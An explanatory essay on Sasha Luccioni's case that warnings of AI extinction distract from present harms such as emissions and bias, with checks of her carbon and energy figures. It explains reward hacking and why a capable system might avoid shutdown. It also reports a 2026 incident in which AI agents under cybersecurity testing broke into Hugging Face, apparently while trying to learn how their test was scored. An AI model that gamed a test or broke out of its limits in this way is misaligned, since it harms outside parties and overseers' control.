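# Sasha Luccioni's case that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms

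## Who Sasha Luccioni is and what the dispute is about

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist in Montreal who measures the energy use and carbon dioxide emissions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. She is also a prominent critic of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Her first TED talk, on what she considers the real dangers of AI, had passed a million views by January 2024, according to her website. Since 2023 she has argued in that talk, an op-ed and interviews that discussing extinction draws attention away from the harms AI systems already cause through emissions, discrimination and the use of people's work without their consent.

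Others share Luccioni's view, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Proponents argue that talent, money and attention are scarce, so whatever goes to an unlikely future catastrophe is lost to people whom AI is hurting now, many of them in groups that were already badly off. They are making a causal claim that more attention to extinction leads to less attention, money or law-making for present harms. Accepting or rejecting that claim doesn't commit someone to a view on whether the risk of extinction is real.

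### From dictionary skills to carbon accounting

Luccioni completed her doctorate at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) in 2018, on a computer tutor that teaches dictionary skills to trainee teachers of French, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. She worked on dialogue systems at the software company Nuance and then joined Morgan Stanley's AI research centre. There, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*, she saw how fast companies were adopting AI and how little thought they gave to the climate. She quit to look for uses of AI that would help.

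From 2019 to 2021 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Under his direction she led a project that made pictures of what climate change might do to particular places. It used generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. The two also wrote a paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*. Bengio later became one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, so the dispute is partly between former collaborators.

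In 2021 Luccioni joined Hugging Face, a company whose platform many developers use to share open AI models. She co-chaired the carbon working group of BigScience, an open research collaboration that trained a large language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text). She also helped develop CodeCarbon, a free tool that estimates the emissions from training and running a model.

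Luccioni left Hugging Face in 2026, though many descriptions still place her there, and a page of her own website still lists the job as current. TIME's 2024 profile introduced her as the company's climate and AI lead, which was correct when it appeared. Hemmadi (2026), in *This leading researcher wants to make the AI boom more sustainable*, wrote on 13 May that she had "recently left". That day she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, with Gamazaychikov as chief executive and Luccioni as chief scientific officer.

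The firm sells research and advice to companies that use AI. Most such companies buy access to someone else's model and cannot choose the chip or data centre it runs on, Gamazaychikov told Latitude Media. They can still choose the model and put conditions in a contract. The firm finds out where a client uses AI, estimates the environmental impact and sets the client up to keep measuring it. The founders also want buyers to ask suppliers awkward questions before signing, such as whether any of their data centres generate power from gas off the public grid.

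In Hemmadi's example of the work, a client wants to know the carbon footprint of the software that transcribes its meetings. The firm would devise a test that accounts for different models and lengths of recording, then use it to compare the cost and accuracy of open-source alternatives. A small model is often good enough. With the client's permission, the firm would publish the results. BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture* adds that the firm builds measuring tools to order and does not sell packaged software.

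All this gives Luccioni a commercial interest in companies worrying about AI's footprint. But she made her argument about extinction three years before the firm existed, so it cannot have come from the business. Her view of what changes the industry does seem to have shifted. Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, reports that she has become more convinced that customers' demands may be more effective than criticism alone.

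### The argument for existential risk

In this dispute, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also includes a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from.

The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe starts with how capable AI could become. Several large companies intend to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most mental work, and there is no obvious reason why progress would stop at the human level.

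Engineers train a modern AI system against some measure of success rather than writing out its aims line by line. The system can do well on that measure without doing what its makers wanted, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Roytburg and Miller trace the technical study of such failures to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worries of writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom into a research programme. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach to that purpose, harming people without malice because they are in the way.

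With ordinary software, engineers would notice the mistake and fix it. Advocates of the argument doubt that this would work on a system more capable than its supervisors. People may be unable to judge work they cannot follow, and a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions that some researchers compare humanity's position to that of other species, whose survival came to depend on what humans did with the environment.

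None of these steps is certain. The same report points out that losing control of a system need not end in catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also found, in January 2025, that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to disaster only in general terms. In 2024 researchers also disagreed about whether the dangerous kind of system was coming, and some cited in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) saw little progress towards it. They were judging the AI of the time, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

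Advocates also reply that the risk need not be likely to deserve attention. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors distinguish an event's probability from its severity, and argue that a very severe event can be just as worrying even if it is unlikely. As a rough illustration, a one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 80 million deaths on average.

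Some people also count future generations. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and on that view extinction is even worse because it also removes everyone who might have lived later. Critics often treat longtermism and concern about extinction as inseparable, but someone who cares only about people now living can still arrive at the 80 million figure. The dispute is then over whether the one per cent is right.

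### The researchers of present harms

Research on AI's present harms is mostly called AI ethics, and research on catastrophe is mostly called AI safety, though the labels are loose. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures. Ethics papers deal mainly with bias, fairness and harm to people from systems in use, and they cover working conditions and the environment, Luccioni's field, much more than safety papers do. Words about catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, along with terms for technical faults such as backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

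The two groups also explain failure differently. Suppose a program that screens job applicants turns down qualified women because it learned from a company's past hiring. A safety researcher would tend to see a badly specified objective and look for a better one. An ethics researcher would see an old injustice carried into a new system, and would ask who decided to use the program, whose interests it serves and how a rejected applicant can appeal. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics grew stronger once systems in use began to do visible, documented harm. AI safety took its framing from Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were thinking about machines that did not yet exist.

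Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025, sorted them into the two fields by keyword and looked at who wrote with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations were within one field. That figure may understate how many people work in both, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were classed as "mixed", having used keywords from both lists. Even so, just 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields.

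### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two short texts turned this distance into a public quarrel in the spring of 2023. The first was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

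The letter's case rests on four questions: whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The first two concern things that were arguably already under way, and the letter's remedies include liability for harm that AI causes and ways of marking synthetic content. The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want a ban on AI research in general or on products already for sale.

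Bengio is listed first among the prominent signatories, followed by Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook), Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, also signed. Three years later, Mila (2026) announced a partnership with Luccioni's new firm the day after the firm launched, and Pisano welcomed it. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810.

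The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected how the letter used their work. They replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wrote that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour, and they called longtermism a dangerous ideology. Mitchell, then Luccioni's colleague at Hugging Face, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

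The extinction statement followed on 30 May, sponsored by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It calls for no specific action, which probably helped it attract signatures. Bengio signed again, this time with Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The heads of the leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, though they were not among the pause letter's prominent signatories. So did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

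The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk does not mention present harms. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls addressing them crucial, but far more people read the statement than the release. A writer for Fortune (2023) immediately complained that the statement, like the pause letter, drew attention to long-term risks and away from propaganda and bias. Luccioni objected to both the statement and the letter.

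### The dispute in late 2026

The researchers have not settled the dispute. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likens the debate to a snake eating its own tail. Some of those involved have tried to reconcile the two sides. One is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the extinction statement and has since worked to identify what the two fields share.

The biggest change is that leaders of AI companies are now asking for restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. He still opposes a general pause. The 2023 sentence committed its signatories to nothing, but these rules would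 bind Amodei's own company and its rivals. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

Luccioni, too, wants outsiders to oversee AI companies, but for different reasons. Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026) covers a talk she gave on Maui in August and an interview afterwards, in which she spoke about data centres' emissions and about companies that take artists' work from the web without permission or pay. She said, "The real danger is the lack of corporate accountability."

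## Luccioni's objections to the 2023 warnings

Luccioni answered the pause letter within weeks in a WIRED op-ed of April 2023, *The Call to Halt 'Dangerous' AI Research Ignores a Simple Truth*. She welcomed the attention to AI's risks but thought the letter focused on the wrong ones. She argued that nobody could enforce a pause, because people do AI research in companies, universities and online competitions all over the world. She also wrote that AI systems only looked intelligent. In her view, the dangers in the letter were hypothetical, and dwelling on them meant overlooking predictive policing (software that guesses where crime will happen or who will commit it) and discrimination by algorithms.

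She was blunter with reporters. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, she called the letter "essentially misdirection" and its remedy vague and ineffective. Two months later, the extinction statement came out, signed by company heads. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she said companies like OpenAI were using extinction to "control the narrative" and draw the public's attention away from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce.

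That November, the Montreal newspaper La Presse interviewed her with Ravy Por, another Quebec AI specialist, under the headline "Elles n'ont pas peur de l'IA" ("They are not afraid of AI"). The headline fits her view of extinction better than her view of the AI industry, as her remarks on Maui in 2026 show.

Luccioni's newest and longest statement of the case is *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), written with Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University. They treat the alarm about AI as a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public outrage far out of proportion to the harm that prompted it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI comes from the people selling it, whereas in Cohen's cases the authorities usually raise the alarm about a group of outsiders.

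Across these pieces, Luccioni argues that the risks are hypothetical, that a pause cannot be carried out, that AI systems only seem intelligent, that companies gain from talk of extinction, and that such talk diverts attention from present harms. Some people accept the last of these, the distraction claim, without the rest. According to Vice, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, said in 2023 that loss of control was a valid long-term concern but that people had repeatedly used it to divert attention from present harms.

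### Whether a pause could work

In WIRED, Luccioni objects to a broader pause than the letter proposed. The letter's pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Someone entering an online competition in 2023 could not have trained such a system, because training one took an enormous number of specialised chips, which few companies had. A government enforcing the pause would have had to watch some large data centres, which is much easier than watching every researcher. In their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan similarly suggest that governments could monitor who is using large amounts of computing power, and for what.

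Her complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The letter gave no test for whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The US government tried to be more exact later in 2023, with an executive order that set reporting requirements for developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Luccioni and LaCroix say that rule was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. Regulators would have to keep updating any such threshold, because developers keep learning how to get the same ability out of less computing.

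Nobody paused, and six months later Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". This is decent evidence that competing firms won't stop voluntarily, but much weaker evidence about whether governments could make them, since none tried.

Some of those worried about extinction had also long assumed that slowing AI was hopeless. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes fun of them for spending over a decade trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI while thinking it delusional to ask a number of people to stop building a dangerous one. The essay takes no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but it criticizes people for dismissing the idea before examining it.

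The best evidence against Luccioni here comes from her own paper. She and LaCroix list places that have temporarily halted the construction of data centres, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, where the government put 49 projects on hold. The reasons were local, such as electricity, land and public anger, and a company refused in one place can build in another. Still, governments evidently can stop the physical growth of AI when enough voters want them to. It remains true that a voluntary pause failed, and that a compulsory one would need a workable definition and agreement among several governments. Those obstacles are serious, but a pause is better described as "unlikely" than "impossible".

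### Parrots and proofs

In the op-ed Luccioni called current AI systems "stochastic parrots", a phrase from the title of Bender and Gebru's paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase describes a program that strings words together according to how they tended to follow one another in its training text, without reference to their meaning, much as a parrot repeats speech. The paper criticized large models' environmental impact and biases, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* points out, and was not mainly about intelligence. But by 2023 the phrase stood for one side of an argument about GPT-4, and "sparks of general intelligence" for the other, as T-invariant's *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot* describes.

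People use the phrase to mean at least two things. One, that a language model can only rearrange what it has read and so will never come up with anything new, has been refuted. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted them, in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". There was no existing solution for the model to repeat. When Luccioni told Maui News in August that AI is "just remixing human creativity", she was talking about art and artists who had not been paid, but the remark no longer holds as a general account of what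 these systems can do.

The other meaning is that a model understands nothing, however good its output. Luccioni and LaCroix rely on a careful version of this claim. They compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests, where a score stands in for certain skills, and those skills stand in for an underlying ability that nobody can observe directly. Either inference can fail, so a system that performs a task well may lack the ability we would credit to a person who did the same. Mathematicians who accept the new proofs partly agree. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the discipline's best-known prize, wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

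This version of the objection may well be right, but it does little to answer the warnings. The argument for existential risk is about what a system can do and what its training leads it to aim at. A chess program can beat every human player without understanding what winning means. An AI agent that breaks into someone's computer does the same harm whether or not it understands the flaw it used.

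Luccioni and LaCroix also rely on outdated evidence. They cite an experiment in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 per cent faster but took 19 per cent longer. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger point when they warn that "AI" is a loose word. It covers both huge language models and small programs that look for tumours in scans, and you can learn little about one from a discovery about the other. It is therefore reasonable to ask which systems a warning of extinction refers to, and advocates usually answer that they mean the most capable general ones.

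### How hypothetical the risk is

When the extinction statement appeared, Luccioni objected to its comparisons. She told Vice that climate change and pandemics were already affecting millions of people, whereas the risk of AI destroying humanity was "very hypothetical". But the statement compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change, and nuclear war is an awkward case for her argument. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so one that killed most of humanity is hypothetical too, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should ignore the possibility until it happens.

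*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to people who wanted to set extinction aside, appeals to severity much as Bengio does. The appeal is sound, but severity alone is not enough. Anyone can make up a catastrophe, so there also has to be some reason to think its probability is more than negligible.

Sceptics have a better argument here than calling the risk hypothetical. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), posted last December, points out that sixty years of AI research had produced neither of two supposed precursors of catastrophe: recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same, and strategic misalignment, in which a system deliberately works towards aims its makers do not share. The paper concludes that we should lower our estimate of the danger. That is fair, but anyone who reasons this way has to raise the estimate again if something resembling the precursors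 appears.

Seven months later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, Luccioni's former employer. The evaluator METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This looks a lot like the reward hacking that safety researchers had been describing for years, except that it happened outside the laboratory and harmed another company.

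The break-in shows that capable agents can get past the limits set for them and do real damage for reasons their makers did not intend. It does not show that they wished anyone harm or could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, and the damage was very far from the end of humanity. As Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack cannot by itself establish the probability of extinction, because every step in between needs its own argument. He thinks researchers can still study mechanisms and test components, and forecasters can still state their assumptions and what would change their minds.

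Others are more dismissive. Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026) accepts that AI's risks are real, but holds that nobody can calculate a probability of extinction. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, call claims of an imminent apocalypse spurious and think the reckless expansion of data centres is the bigger threat. They consider the autumn's alarm far out of proportion, and identify the July break-in as the most notable of the incidents behind it.

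So "very hypothetical" applies to fewer risks than it did in 2023, because a small, recoverable loss of control has now happened. Extinction is still hypothetical, and we can't estimate its likelihood from an incident of this size.

Luccioni and LaCroix instead attribute the break-in to a security failure at OpenAI. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made it seem like a quirk of the technology, when people should have been asking about corporate responsibility and product safety. Their footnote understates the incident, reporting only that OpenAI's agents "accessed the Internet" to examine data on Hugging Face. But they are right about responsibility. California sued OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is a mistake, though, to treat the two explanations as rivals, because OpenAI failed to contain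 its agents and the agents did something nobody had told them to do. A company that knows its agents might behave this way bears more responsibility when they do.

### What companies gain

Luccioni and LaCroix describe two ways companies profit from warning about their own products. The first is advertising, since saying that a technology could destroy civilisation makes it sound powerful and therefore valuable. The second is protection from competitors, since large laboratories can bear licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures more easily than small firms or open-source projects can. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) makes the same accusation about this September's warnings.

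The point about competitors is plausible, since established firms in many industries have benefited from costly rules. The advertising theory is less convincing. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and would gain as much as anyone from a belief in AI's power, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave an interview in September that the New York Times headlined "Jensen Huang Thinks A.I. Alarmism Has Gone Too Far". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises another doubt, citing agreements that suggest OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, which would be odd if the company were using one harm to hide the rest.

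Brauner and Chan reply that most signatories of the extinction statement, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry, and that more than 100 were professors of AI. The two helped to write the statement and collect signatures, so they are hardly neutral, but anyone can check the list. The pause letter fits Luccioni's theory in a different way, because two of its signatories stood to gain if OpenAI paused. Vice found that nobody from OpenAI had signed it, while Musk, who launched the rival company xAI that summer, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, both had.

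Some of this year's loudest warnings have come from people attacking the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Riehl, 2026, *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*). The Montreal researcher David Krueger told Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*) that the industry's own plan for a slowdown was far too weak. Luccioni and LaCroix name chief executives, chief scientists and major investors as the main people spreading alarm. But on their second page they also mention warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers, which the marketing theory does not explain.

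If every signatory had been a chief executive with shares to sell, readers would have good reason not to take their word for the danger, but the danger would be no smaller. People who distrust Sam Altman can still examine the argument about training and control for themselves. Luccioni now has a commercial interest of her own, and her measurements should likewise be judged by how she made them.

Motive matters more when a company proposes a law. It is then sensible to ask who would pay for the law and which competitors it would shut out.

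### What Luccioni wants instead

In the WIRED op-ed, Luccioni also called for developers to disclose where their training data came from and how their safety filters worked. She wanted outside auditors to have real access to models, because researchers could reach the newest ones only through interfaces that companies controlled and could change overnight. She wanted laws requiring companies to fix the problems auditors found. She also wanted researchers to agree on what work is acceptable, and was helping to lead the writing of a code of ethics for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

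Luccioni and LaCroix keep most of this in their 2026 paper and put more weight on law. They argue that existing rules on negligence, consumer protection and competition apply to AI companies, and that new rules should deal with particular uses, as Colorado's law does with discrimination in hiring. They also want companies to publish energy and carbon figures, and they favour watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated.

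A lot of this would suit the people she disagrees with. The pause letter called for safety protocols that independent experts would audit. Brauner and Chan also want compulsory outside audits, along with human oversight of critical decisions and more public money for researchers outside industry. They give the example of a health system's program that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. An auditor would want to catch that whether they were looking for bias or for systems that pursue the wrong objective.

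They disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. Luccioni and LaCroix object to "AI exceptionalism", which treats AI as too new for ordinary law to handle. But much of ordinary law takes effect after the harm is done. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program can sue, and the threat of a lawsuit may make the next company more careful, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Anyone who thinks that risk is more than negligible will want checks before a dangerous system is trained or released. Luccioni's audits could provide those checks only if they came early enough and regulators had the power to block the training or release.

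She and LaCroix even offer a precedent for acting early. They cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to show that law can keep up with a changing field. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while the science was still developing, then amended the rules as scientific panels reported back. By 1987, however, scientists had already measured the hole in the ozone layer, and no one has a comparable measurement for extinction by AI.

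## The harms Luccioni measured: energy, carbon and bias

Luccioni has measured several of the harms that she thinks deserve more attention than extinction. They were the subject of her first TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think* (2023). A stranger had emailed her that her work would end humanity, and she replied that existential risk was a distraction from AI's "current, very tangible impacts". She told the audience that nobody really knows what AI will do in 10 or 20 years, but that tools for measuring its effects today can help companies, legislators and users make better choices. GoTranscript's *AI Researcher Discusses Current Impacts and Future Directions for Sustainable AI* (2024) transcribes the full talk, which contains many figures. Most of them hold up, though some are less meaningful than the talk made them seem.

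### The carbon cost of BLOOM

The BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM, a large language model, in France in 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023), Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat calculated the emissions from training using the hours the chips ran, the power each chip drew and the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour.

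Training took 118 days and 1,082,990 chip-hours. Each chip was rated at 400 watts. French electricity, which comes largely from nuclear plants, had a carbon intensity of about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour.

1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh

433,196 kWh × 57 g = 24.7 tonnes

These are the 25 tonnes Luccioni mentioned in the talk. The calculation uses the chips' maximum rated power rather than measured consumption, though the team saw the chips running at close to full capacity. It excludes the power that servers, cooling and network equipment draw whether or not a program is running, which added 14.6 tonnes. Making the hardware added another 11.2, for a total of 50.5. BigScience also trained smaller models to work out how to build the large one, and the whole project came to about 124 tonnes.

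The team's power measurements allow a rough check. The cluster drew about 200 kilowatts in total during training. Over 118 days that comes to roughly 567,000 kWh, or 32 tonnes of emissions, while the separate estimates for running and idling add up to 39 tonnes. Those estimates are therefore probably a little high, but roughly right.

The talk's comparison with driving is less reliable. Luccioni said that 25 tonnes was like driving a car five times around the planet. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) gives a rate of about 390 grams a mile for an average American petrol car. At that rate, 25 tonnes is equivalent to driving around the planet only two and a half times.

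### Why GPT-3 emitted 20 times more

Luccioni then said that similar models such as GPT-3 emit 20 times more carbon. The GPT-3 figure comes from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, most of whom worked at Google. They put its training at 1,287,000 kWh and 552 tonnes, including 10 per cent for the data centre's own overhead. Without the overhead, GPT-3 compares with BLOOM like this:

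| | BLOOM | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kWh) | 433,000 | 1,170,000 | 2.7 |
| Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | 57 | 429 | 7.5 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 25 | 502 | 20 |

Training GPT-3 used 2.7 times as much energy as training BLOOM, and each unit of that energy emitted 7.5 times as much carbon, so its total emissions were about 20 times as high. On BLOOM's French electricity, GPT-3 would have emitted about 67 tonnes, and on GPT-3's electricity, BLOOM would have emitted about 186. Most of the gap therefore comes from the electricity supply. Patterson's team assumed that GPT-3's electricity emitted 429 grams of carbon per kilowatt-hour, because they used the American average for Microsoft's data centre.

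The BLOOM paper explains all this, but the talk did not. A listener could easily have concluded that OpenAI had been 20 times as wasteful. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its own language models, avoids the problem by applying one carbon intensity to every model it compares.

Luccioni also complained that technology companies were not measuring or disclosing their emissions. That was too sweeping, since Google had measured several of its models for the 2021 paper and OpenAI had supplied power data for GPT-3. But outsiders have had to estimate the footprint of later models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that training GPT-4 emitted about 15,000 tonnes, roughly 600 times BLOOM's 25.

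Such estimates can go badly wrong. The same study's method gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published figures of 50 to 80, because it makes different assumptions about where the training took place and what electricity it used. In 2019 Emma Strubell, who later co-wrote *Power Hungry Processing*, and her colleagues made a much larger error when they estimated the emissions from an automated search for a better model design. Patterson and colleagues showed that the estimate was 88 times too high for Google's data centres, mainly because Strubell's team did not realise that Google had searched with small stand-ins for the full model. Newspapers then misreported the figure as the emissions from training a single model. Google could correct the error because it had the records, which is a good argument for disclosure even for someone who suspects that the critics exaggerate.

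### Measuring each use

A company trains a model once and may then run it billions of times. For *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni and colleagues tested 88 models on ten tasks, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative, summarizing articles and generating images. They ran models on batches of 1,000 requests, repeated each run ten times, and used the same type of chip and the same data centre throughout.

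Luccioni and her colleagues measured electricity use with CodeCarbon, a free tool she helped develop. It runs alongside a program, records the energy that the graphics chips, main processor and memory use, and converts it to emissions using the local grid's carbon intensity. It only works for someone with access to the machine, so the public can't use it on ChatGPT.

Sorting text took an average of 0.002 kWh per 1,000 requests, writing text took 0.047 kWh, and making images took 2.9 kWh. The least efficient image model used about half a smartphone charge per picture. General-purpose models used far more energy than small specialized ones for the same sorting tasks.

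That last result is probably where the talk's "14 times more carbon" comes from. A small model built to judge whether a review was favourable emitted 0.32 grams per 1,000 requests. BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose relative of BLOOM, emitted 4.67 grams, or 14.6 times as much. The small model can only label text, so it could not do the task Luccioni gave as an example on stage, which was telling a knock-knock joke. The difference was proportionally smaller for writing summaries, where the specialized models emitted 4 to 10 grams and the general ones 20 to 30.

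The study also estimates when the energy used to run a model overtakes the energy used to train it. Training and fine-tuning BLOOMz-7B took 59,257 kWh, and each request took about 0.0001 kWh, so requests would use as much energy as training and fine-tuning after about 593 million of them. A service with ten million daily users, each sending one request a day, would reach that number in about two months.

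These were small models by today's standards. The largest general-purpose one had 11 billion parameters, and each request in the text-writing test was for only ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The study is good evidence that the choice of model and task greatly affects energy use, but it doesn't establish how much energy a request to a current chatbot uses.

Luccioni's AI Energy Score was meant to keep such comparisons up to date. In her October 2025 talk, transcribed in Metacast's *We’re doing AI all wrong. Here’s how to get it right* (2025), she said the project had tested more than 100 open models and given them one to five stars for energy efficiency. SmolLM, a very small model, used 0.007 watt-hours to name the capital of Canada, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used 150 times as much (about one watt-hour). The big AI companies declined to have their models evaluated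 by her method, so the scores leave out many of the models people use most.

### One request and the whole industry

According to Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text request to the Gemini app in May 2025 emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Emissions per request had fallen 44-fold in a year.

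These are tiny amounts. Someone who sent 100 such requests a day for a year would cause about 1.1 kilograms of emissions, as much as an average American petrol car emits in three miles.

The figures cover only text requests, and a median doesn't show how much energy the longest requests use. They also credit Google for the clean electricity it buys under contract, so the power stations actually supplying a data centre may have emitted more than reported.

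The bigger difficulty is that low emissions per request can still add up to a large total. In the 2025 talk Luccioni said that the first phase of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas would emit 3.7 million tonnes a year once it was running, as much as Iceland. That is about 150,000 times BLOOM's 25 tonnes. At Google's rate per request, those emissions would cover about 40 requests a day for every person on Earth. Some of the mismatch comes from different ways of counting emissions. But it also suggests that a short text question is a poor guide to what the new data centres are for, since they also train models, make video and run agents that work for hours.

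The Creative Process cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres use up to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. *Power Hungry Processing* gave a figure of 1 to 1.3 per cent for 2022. Both figures include data centres that handle email and stream films, so AI's share is smaller.

The trend in energy use is more worrying than the current level. In 2021 Patterson's team pointed out that data centres' energy use had risen by only 6 per cent since 2010 while their computing capacity had grown by 550 per cent, because efficiency gains had absorbed almost all the growth. But *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that AI is now driving a surge in American electricity demand, and that developers use each gain in efficiency to make models more capable instead of saving energy. It also found that companies put speed of construction ahead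 of other considerations.

The harm can also be serious locally even when the global percentage is small. In 2025, Luccioni gave the example of South Memphis, where she said residents were suing Musk's company xAI over air pollution from 35 gas turbines that powered its data centre.

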